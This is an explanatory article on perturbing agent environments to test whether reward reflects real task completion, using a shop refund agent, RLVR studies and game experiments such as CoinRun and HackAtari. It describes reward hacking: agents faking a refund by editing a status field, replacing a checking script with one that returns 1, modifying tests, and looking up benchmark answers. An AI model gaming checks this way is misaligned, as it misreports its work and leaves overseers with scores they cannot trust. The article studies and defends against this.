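# Environment perturbation as a test of whether an agent's reward reflects real task completion

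## How an agent can earn its reward without completing the task

Environment perturbation is a way to test an AI agent by deliberately changing the setting it works in and measuring the effect on its score. An agent is a program that takes a series of steps toward an assigned task, such as fixing a bug, crossing a game level or handling a customer's complaint. Today it is usually a large language model connected to tools. A second program normally checks whether the agent succeeded, because nobody has time to read thousands of runs. That program can be wrong, and an agent can also satisfy it for reasons that have little to do with the task.

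Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a tablet arrived broken, and the shop's agent is told to refund order 1042. The *environment* is everything the agent can read or alter: the shop's database, the tools for looking up orders and sending payments, and the chat with the customer. Its *state* is its contents at a given moment; at the start, order 1042 has the status "delivered" and no refund exists. Each tool call or message is an *action*, and one run, from the instruction to the agent's last step, is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far (for a language model, the trained network). When the episode ends, a short script checks the orders table and returns 1 if the status of order 1042 is "refunded", and 0 otherwise. This script is the *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether a run counts as a success.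 Its output serves as a score in evaluation and as the *reward* in training, which is the number that training is meant to increase.

Published benchmarks are structured in much the same way. For example, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task as a description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier that compares the starting state with the final one.

The shop wants more than one changed field. The rules for a refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) require it to establish who the customer is, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorised amount and tell the customer only what it has observed. The money must also go to the right place. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which a customer who paid with a gift card wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's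 policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. In a returns task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the first refund comes back as "processing", and only a later lookup shows whether it completed or failed. *Real completion* is the state of affairs the task's author wanted, whether or not the verifier detects it.

### Where the score and the work come apart

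The script in the example reads one field. An agent that sets this field to "refunded" with a database-editing tool, but never sends a payment, earns the reward. So does an agent that mistakenly refunds the wrong amount. Both runs are *false positives*, meaning that the verifier accepts them although the agent did not complete the task correctly. A better verifier checks more than this one field. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, specifies a function for τ²-bench that receives the whole dialogue and the database before and after the run. The function must also reject a run if the agent changed the database when it should have refused the request.

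Software tests have the same weakness as the one-field script. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch already known to be wrong that still passed the tests. The attacker was deliberately searching for weaknesses in the tests, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents exploit them.

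If an agent can write to the folder that holds the checking script, it can replace the script with a single line that returns 1. It can also copy the right row from the expected final database if the folder contains a copy. Late in 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, collected cases of both kinds. METR, which evaluates AI models, had seen models modify tests or scoring code. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified had searched a repository's version history and found information about later versions of the code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

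Suppose the shop has a flawless verifier that nobody can tamper with, but in every practice episode the order that needs a refund is the customer's most recent one, at the top of the list. A policy of refunding the top row earns full reward, and each of those refunds is genuine. But the policy refunds the wrong order when a customer complains about an older one. It is a *shortcut*, a way of earning reward that works only because of an incidental feature of the environment or the verifier.

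Verifiers can also reject correct work. Say the customer had split the payment for order 1042 across two cards. The agent correctly sends two partial refunds, the shop's software records the status as "refunded in parts", and the script returns 0. This is a *false negative*, a run that the verifier rejects although the agent completed the task correctly. False negatives can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers that found 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the answer key only in language, layout or notation. By their account, programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

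*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the usual definition of the false-positive rate, which is the number of wrongly accepted outputs divided by the number of outputs that are truly wrong. This is different from the share of recorded successes that are false. If an agent fails in 90 of 100 runs and the verifier accepts a tenth of those failures, there are 9 false successes alongside 10 real ones, so nearly half of the recorded successes are false.

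### What training does with a verifier's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training adjusts its policy to make the behaviour in high-reward episodes more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks a language model's outputs and assigns the reward. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and the script accepts two attempts, one with a real payment and one with only an edited status field. The average reward is 0.25, and both accepted attempts are about 1.7 standard deviations above it, so training reinforces them equally. Evaluating the agent with this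 script would overstate its success, and training with it makes the agent more likely to fake the refund again.

The harm from a verifier error depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, with errors planted in an otherwise exact verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy, because they stopped using that format. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number in its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. The trigger word "Certainly" did less damage (64.3%), presumably because a model can open with it and still do the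 sum.

Reward can rise while correctness falls, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If *p* is the share of runs the verifier accepts and *q* is the share of accepted runs that are wrong, then correct runs make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total, assuming the verifier never rejects correct work. For example, if training raises *p* from 50% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up but the share of correct runs drops from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever *p* times the rate at which *q* rises exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* rises.

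These failures are not inevitable, and one careful experiment found hardly any harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 programming exercises, rewarding some with the exercises' original tests (about three each) and others with roughly a hundred extra tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and when Zhang audited the 2,821 programs that only those tests had accepted, 47.57% contained real bugs. Yet the two groups finished 0.20 points apart on exercises held back from training. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang limits the claims to training of that length and models of that size. Gupta and Joshi, who searched the literature up to September 2026, found audits of the verifiers used for agents but no studies of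 training on them. Applying these results from sums and short programs to something like refunds therefore takes some guesswork.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

The agent that edits the status field and the agent that refunds the top row have different faults that need different repairs. Editing the field is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment without doing the intended task. The shop can fix the script or remove the editing tool. Refunding the top row is *goal misgeneralization*, which means learning to pursue something that merely coincided with the rewarded goal during training, even though the reward itself was correct. Changing the script wouldn't help here, because it scored every episode correctly. The shop would need training episodes in which the order appears elsewhere in the list.

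Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the first fault in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which training optimises, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. The proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible randomised policies, only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a constant reward or one equivalent to the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive, but notes that a better definition is difficult to write because it must separate a reasonable proxy from a reward that never had anything to do with the task, and must specify how low the true reward has to fall to count as hacking.

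Whether an agent has earned its reward without completing the task does not depend on the agent's intent. NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, without assuming that the system represents the goal internally or desires it.

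In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that crashes or flails there has failed to generalize its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first demonstrations. In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran capably to the end of the level, past a coin the researchers had moved. Shah and colleagues found another case in a language model. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, where the model had to ask the user for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", with nothing missing, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

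A high score in an unchanged environment exposes neither fault. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape. They note that nobody can tell these two rules apart as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

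Moya and colleagues prove that reward hacking cannot be detected from the record of an RLVR run if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. The complete record, including every prompt, response, verdict and parameter, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted responses are right or some are wrong, so any alarm built on it would go off equally often in both cases. A person can add information the record lacks by reading the transcripts and checking the payments. An experimenter can also add it by changing the environment in a way whose consequences for the task are known beforehand.

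### Where the methods come from

Programmers had a similar worry about their own tests, and in 1978 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed *mutation testing*, which plants known errors in correct work to measure how many of them a test detects. Each altered copy of a program is a mutant, and the test's grade is the percentage of mutants it catches, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) summarises the proposal as resting on a conjecture that tests which uncover simple errors will also uncover much more complex ones. A follow-up by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, made explicit the further assumption that a competent programmer wrote the program, so if it is wrong it is at least close to right. That assumption seems less safe for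 an agent trained against the test, whose wrong answers may be nowhere near a correct one.

*Fault injection*, a technique from the engineering of dependable computers, means deliberately causing errors in a running system to observe how the system or its user responds. By 1997, when Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer surveyed the field in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, engineers were bombarding chips with heavy ions and using software to corrupt memory. Ferrari, a tool from the University of Texas, interrupted a program at a chosen point and changed the contents of a register or memory location. Ftape, from the University of Illinois, flipped individual bits. Engineers wanted to see whether a system detected a fault, isolated it and recovered. Hsueh and colleagues also noted that the method can only study faults someone has thought to emulate, a limit that still holds.

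Netflix later applied the idea to its production systems, using a set of programs called the Simian Army to cause failures on purpose. Gupta traces what is now called chaos engineering to these programs and uses it to test agents.

An older line of research in animal psychology studies similar shortcuts under the name "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the early 1990s about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats can barely see such differences. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

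## What a change to the environment can reveal

Controlling for odour left the maze as easy to solve by sight as before, so rats that could see the colours should still have found their way. Tests of AI agents follow the same reasoning. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to the environment, its tools, its records or its reward. The experimenter predicts how the change should affect an honest solution, then compares this prediction with the reward.

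### Neutral and breaking changes

A *neutral change* leaves an honest solution working, so the agent should still succeed. In the online shop, the experimenter can list the customer's orders in random order, and an agent that looks for order 1042 will still find it. A *breaking change* makes the work wrong, incomplete or impossible, so reward should fall. The experimenter can cancel the payment for a correct refund but leave the status field at "refunded". Reward can either persist or fall after each kind of change, which gives four possible results.

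| | Reward kept | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral change** | Expected of an honest solution, but also of a shortcut that the change did not disturb | A shortcut failed, the agent is brittle, the task became harder, or the verifier rejected correct work |
| **Breaking change** | The verifier accepted bad work, or the change did not really break it | The verifier caught this particular fault |

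An agent that always refunds the top row loses its reward when the experimenter shuffles the list. A verifier that reads only the status field still returns 1 after the experimenter cancels the payment. Both results are informative because they contradict what we would expect if the reward reflected real task completion. The opposite results are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent that still earns its reward after the shuffle may depend on some other coincidence, such as the relevant order always being the most expensive one, and a verifier that detects a cancelled payment may still accept a payment of the wrong amount.

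All of this assumes that the experimenter has labelled the change correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct runs in two benchmarks of everyday computer tasks and submitted the results to the benchmarks' own verifiers. One edit repeated the last action that wrote data. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the verifiers accepted 39 of the 48 runs with this edit. In 33 of those 39, the repeated call added no new write to the database. The other six left extra data behind, such as a duplicate payment request, and Abrich counts only those as confirmed false positives. Abrich told the two groups apart with an *end-state check*, an inspection of the final state that is independent of the verifier under test.

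The experimenter's predictions can also be incomplete. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate computers, includes deliberate corruptions with a list of the checks each one should fail. One corruption rewrote a record, and the checker correctly flagged both the record and the agent's final report, which no longer matched it. The list had omitted the second failure, so the result was counted as a miss.

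The simplest way to check that a change is neutral is to run a known correct solution in the altered environment. If the solution fails, the change was not neutral. Success shows that at least one legitimate route remains, though it may be longer than before. Showing that a change makes a task impossible is harder, because the agent may find a legitimate route that the experimenter overlooked. For example, if the shop's refund tool is down, its policy may allow the agent to hand the case to a human colleague.

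### Where to make the change

Shuffling the order list tests the policy by changing the environment in which the agent acts. The agent starts again in the altered environment with the same verifier, so any difference should come from how the agent responds. The change can also happen partway through a run, which makes it possible to vary when the contrary evidence appears. However, the verifier may read the part of the environment that changed. If a script looks for the refund in the first row of a table, shuffling the table can make the script fail even when the agent completes the task correctly.

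Cancelling the payment behind a completed refund changes finished work, so it tests the verifier without running an agent. Abrich's audit never calls a language model, so it can compare the verdict on a correct run with the verdict on the same run plus one edit, without randomness from a model's choices. But it cannot show whether an agent would ever make the mistake that the edit introduces.

If an answer is reusable, like a rule or a program, the experimenter can keep it fixed and have the verifier score it on an altered copy of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does this with puzzles in which a model must find a rule for which trains travel east. A real rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A model can instead state that train0 is eastbound, which is true and passes a verifier that only checks the labels. An *isomorphic* copy of the puzzle has the same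 logical structure but different surface details, such as new names for the trains. The rule about red cars still works in the copy, but the statement about train0 does not. The method needs only the model's output, so outsiders can use it on commercial models they cannot inspect internally. It would not work for a task like issuing a refund, because a refund in one database has no meaning in another.

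Changing the reward during training tests the learning process. Zhang's comparison of weak and strong test suites did this. Such experiments can show whether a policy will learn to use a flaw that the experimenter already knows about, a question the other designs leave unanswered. They also take by far the most compute, because every condition requires its own training run.

### Measuring a drop in success

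Suppose the shop has 200 test tasks. The agent passes 160 of them in a *clean run*, meaning a run of the same tasks without the perturbation. The experimenter shuffles the order lists and runs the agent again. Now 56 of the 160 earlier passes fail, and 6 tasks that failed before pass. The *paired drop* compares each task with itself:

paired drop = (passes lost − passes gained) / number of tasks = (56 − 6) / 200 = 25 percentage points

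Some of those 56 tasks would have failed anyway, because language-model agents do not behave the same way every time. The experimenter therefore runs the agent a second time with nothing changed.

| | Passes lost | Passes gained | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clean run | – | – | 160 |
| Run with shuffled lists | 56 | 6 | 110 |
| Second clean run | 16 | 6 | 150 |

The second clean run loses 16 of the original passes, so the shuffle accounts for an excess of 56 − 16 = 40 losses. That is 40/160, or 25% of the clean passes. (It is a coincidence that this equals the paired drop. The paired drop is a share of all 200 tasks and includes the random losses.)

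Sixteen random losses is a realistic number, since real agents are about this erratic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all five of five attempts, so many of its passes in any single run were partly luck. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it pick the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Small differences appeared early in a run and led the agent toward different solutions.

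Measuring how much results vary without a perturbation takes at least a second clean run. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) used three unchanged runs of each baseline to measure this variation, which it calls the "noise floor". It then compared many single runs of altered agents with this floor. This saves money but assumes that the alteration does not make results more variable. That seems doubtful for a perturbation such as an unreliable tool, which might cause an agent to act quite differently from one run to the next. Repeating the altered run as well would avoid the assumption.

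The precision of this estimate also depends on how many of the tasks are independent. If all 160 were, the excess of 25% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 34%. But benchmarks often produce many tasks from one template by swapping in different names and amounts. Abrich found that in 107 of 109 groups of such variants, every variant received the same verdict after the same edit. If the shop's 200 tasks were five variants each of 40 templates, and variants of a template always received the same verdict, the interval would be more than twice as wide, from about 5% to 45%.

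### Measuring a verifier

Describing a verifier takes the false-positive rate (FPR) introduced earlier and a second number, the *true-positive rate* (TPR), which is the share of correct runs that it accepts. Say the shop's improved verifier accepts 95 of 100 correct runs, and 12 of 100 runs that the experimenter has damaged. *Youden's index*, written *J*, is the difference between the two rates:

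*J* = TPR − FPR = 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain that a perfect verifier has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0, the verifier is equally likely to accept correct and incorrect runs, so its verdict carries no information. Below zero, it is more likely to accept incorrect runs than correct ones, and in their model of training the policy then gets worse.

The share of accepted runs that are correct depends on how often the agent's runs are correct, so the index does not give it. Suppose 600 of an agent's 1,000 runs are correct, and the verifier accepts 570 of those and 48 of the 400 incorrect ones. About 92% of the 618 accepted runs are then correct. The share would be lower for an agent that fails more often.

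Two verifiers with equal *J* can also make very different mistakes. One that accepts 83% of correct runs and no incorrect ones has *J* = 0.83 as well, but every success it records is real. It therefore makes sense to report both acceptance rates, not just their difference.

*J* is more useful for relating changes in the score to changes in real completion. The share of runs that the verifier accepts equals FPR + *J* × (share of runs that are correct). In the example, 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.60 gives 0.618, which matches the 618 accepted runs. As long as the two rates stay fixed, a rise of 10 points in real completion raises the score by 8.3 points, and the experimenter can calculate the real success rate from the score. The rates also need to be similar across tasks. Zhang found that the weak tests did better than chance on average, but the programs they wrongly accepted were concentrated on particular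 exercises. The average can therefore be good even when the verifiers for a few tasks accept almost anything.

### Why planted errors do not give a natural error rate

The figure of 12 in 100 describes the damage the experimenter chose to inflict. A different hundred damaged runs could have given 2 or 50. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, looking for places where they might fail, and accordingly declines to estimate how often the verifiers accept incorrect runs in general. Real agents did make the planted mistake. Among 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 issued the same request twice. All 29 failed, however, so in those runs the duplicate never earned an undeserved pass. (These runs came from a different part of the benchmark, so they cannot settle how often duplicates would slip through on the tasks with the flaw.)

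Small samples weaken the evidence further. *EnvOS* ran one challenge with five corruptions, and the checker rejected all five. These were not a random sample of possible corruptions, but even if they had been, a checker that missed 45% of corruptions would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty. *EnvOS* states that it has no blind estimate of how often the checker misses errors or rejects valid work.

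Evidence from other fields suggests that artificial damage can bias a test's measured performance in either direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how medical tests look better than they are when researchers compare very ill patients with very healthy volunteers. A review of 184 studies found that this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold. By analogy, a verifier that catches a deleted payment might miss a refund that is wrong by a few cents. In software testing, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) recounts earlier findings that errors planted by hand can make a test suite look worse at catching faults than it is, while carefully selected automatic mutants give a good indication of how it handles real faults. But the standard kinds of automatic mutants may include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too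 few errors in algorithms and data structures, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026).

Planted errors can show that a flaw exists, because one confirmed false positive is enough. Estimating how often the flaw matters requires independently checking a sample of the agent's own runs.

Even that estimate can go out of date, because training changes which errors the agent makes. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 runs are wrong, and the verifier catches 35 of them but always misses the other 5. Its false-positive rate is 12.5%. Training discourages unrewarded behaviour, so the 35 caught errors might shrink to 5 while the 5 rewarded ones remain. The false-positive rate would then be 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

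A related problem in medicine is called the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed among high-risk patients will typically detect a smaller share of cases in a lower-risk population. Something similar happens when one language model checks another's answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models make surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, that are easier to reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one verifier in that study rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them got stronger. That verifier had no answer key and the study involved no training, so Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers with a key show the same decline. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's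 own outputs at the start and end of training.

### Rival explanations of a drop

The 40 excess failures after the shuffle could have several causes. The agent may have been using a shortcut, refunding whatever was in the top row. It may be brittle and do worse on any unfamiliar layout. Or the shuffle may have made the task harder, for instance by moving order 1042 to a second page that takes an extra tool call to reach. The success rate alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

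An agent's score may drop after a change to its environment because the change made the task harder. One way to rule this out is to use changes that make the task easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this with simplified Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, and recruited 128 people to check that humans could cope with the changes. If people keep their scores and the agent's score collapses, added difficulty is a poor explanation. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. That is plausible for many of the changes, but the human results cannot rule out brittleness. Some changes only alter colours, and a network trained on a single palette might fail on a new one without having relied on any particular cue.

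Comparing two changes can help distinguish a shortcut from brittleness. The experimenter can shuffle every row except the top one, leaving order 1042 where the agent expects it. The screen looks about as unfamiliar as it does after a full shuffle, but the suspected shortcut still works. An agent that fails only when the top row changes was probably using the top row, and one that fails in both cases is probably brittle. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a similar control for experiments that alter an agent's record of past events, in which the substituted record is equally long but has inert content. The way an agent fails is also evidence. Refunding the wrong order with complete confidence suggests a shortcut, while sending a malformed request suggests brittleness.

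A scripted solver can show how much any competent agent's success rate would fall when the environment changes. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, asked a language model and a scripted planner to move a block with a simulated robot arm, in 75 pairs of episodes with the same starting positions, random seeds and faults. The script succeeded in 64% of episodes and the language model in 44%, but the gap came entirely from 15 of the pairs. In the other 60, which had either no fault or a fault in the arm's sensing, grip or reach, each planner succeeded 33 times. They succeeded and failed in the same episodes, and when the block slipped from the gripper, it did so for both planners.

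The entire gap came from the remaining 15 pairs, where Joy corrupted the planner's output. The language model writes its plan as text that a program must then read, and it scored 0 out of 15. The script hands over its plan without converting it to text, so the corruption never reached it and it scored 15 out of 15. Those pairs measure the fragility of the text format, not planning ability.

Joy also concludes that the language model showed no deficit in reasoning under the physical faults, which goes too far. Both planners finished their plans before the arm moved, so neither could respond when the block fell. The experiment also used one task, one fairly old model (Llama 3) and five episodes for each setting of each fault.

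When the experimenter makes a change in the middle of a run, stopping and restarting the agent may affect the result too. The control for this is a placebo, in which the experimenter restores the run to the same point and lets it continue with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use one to test whether a language model can diagnose another agent's failure. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, issuing refunds and cancelling orders. After a failed run, the diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action. A program restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times over. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. The diagnosis earns the difference:

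repair score = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis chose a step at random and replayed the agent's own action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for all of that recovery. Subtracting the placebo rate brought the score to −0.6 points, or about zero.

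The placebo also has to restart from the same step as the change, because the agent's chance of recovering varies from step to step. In one case the agent recovered unaided in three of five attempts from step 42, but in only one of five from step 43. A model that intervened at step 42 with the wrong refund amount reduced the successes from three to none and scored −60 points. Without a placebo it would have scored zero, as if it had done no harm.

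A placebo is reliable only if the environment is restored accurately. Canale and Soulis check this by replaying every recorded action and confirming that each response from the environment matches the original exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why this check matters. They saved 24 states in a simulation with randomly failing tools, restored several copies of each and continued them with a fixed script. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, so different calls failed after the restart. Saving that position removed every discrepancy. None of the differences changed the final verdict on a run, so comparing only success rates would not have revealed the problem.

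## Changing game worlds to expose learned shortcuts

Video games suit perturbation experiments because a program builds each level, so an experimenter can move one object and leave everything else unchanged.

### The coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, 10 in total, and touching it ends the level. Every level is new, so memorising a sequence of moves does not help. For training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to the end wall, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

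After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. Although this change was neutral, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in a growing share of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further. The habit persisted more in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often elsewhere.

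Counting coins overstates how well these agents have learned to seek the coin, because it often lies on their way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only ran or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which seems plausible, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

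Armstrong and colleagues built another agent with a proprietary method that proposes two possible goals from unrewarded pictures of the new levels and asks a person to choose between them. This agent turned back for coins it had passed, but still collected only 71.70% of the coins. If that is the top of the scale and 55.50% is the bottom, the ordinary agent's result is less than a quarter of the way up.

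Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, to account for coins collected by accident. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

### Choosing the training levels

A designer who already suspects that the coin's position matters can easily fix the problem by adding a few randomly placed coins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether a training program can find levels that expose the shortcut without a designer's help. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. They call a level "distinguishing" if the mouse can get less reward by heading for the corner, and write α for the share of such levels in training.

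Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, so with α = 0.01 its average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the corner perfectly and does badly once distinguishing levels become common. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

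Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain:

regret in a level = best achievable reward in that level − reward the agent achieves

The corner-seeking mouse has high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. *Minimax regret* training aims to make a policy's worst regret as small as possible by pitting the agent against an adversary that picks levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible average score on any mix of the levels, if the policy can see the whole level. Picking levels just because the agent scores badly would work less well, because the adversary could keep choosing mazes where the cheese is unreachable, even though regret in those mazes is zero.

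In practice, the adversary stores levels with high estimated regret, and the agent trains on them. The simpler method, PLR⊥, can only reuse levels that have already appeared by chance, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level, and also the exact value from a program that solves the maze.

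They evaluated the trained agents on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough for ordinary training. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner maze. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three of their games at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. It could also work when training started with no distinguishing levels, if its edits could create them.

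In the third game, Keys and Chests, a mouse earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so gathering every key was a good strategy. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal wasted time collecting surplus keys. Here ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the highest reward so far to estimate the best achievable reward. Chests were so rare in these levels that the agent seldom scored well by luck, so ACCEL underestimated both the best achievable reward and the regret.

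Regret-based training can also stall. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that on some levels, no policy can reduce regret below a certain limit. Once the agent's regret is no higher than that limit on any level, the adversary keeps picking those levels and the agent stops improving on the others. In their experiments, agents trained with their refinement, ReMiDi, kept learning.

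All of this work assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. With a faulty verifier, the method might backfire. One lucky exploit would raise the highest reward recorded for a level, so every legitimate attempt would seem to fall short and the adversary would keep sending the agent back to that level.

### Making Atari games easier

Moving the coin tests one suspected shortcut in one game. Blüml and colleagues extended the approach with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, so added difficulty is less likely to explain a drop in performance. Because the games' source code is proprietary, HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in their memory while they run.

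In Pong, for example, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer's paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The opponent's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, so an agent can learn to watch the opponent. To break the connection, Blüml and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is heading for the agent. Whenever the value is positive, their program resets the opponent to its previous height. This keeps the opponent still until the agent has hit the ball, without changing the ball's motion.

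Pong is played to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, won by 19 in the original game but lost by 15 when the opponent stood still. Maps of the pixels that most influence such agents would not have revealed this weakness, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, much as one would expect for an agent that had not learned a shortcut.

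Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep-learning agent on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games. The table gives typical scores for three of these agents and for human players, before and after a game was changed.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
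| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: red ball and paddle | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

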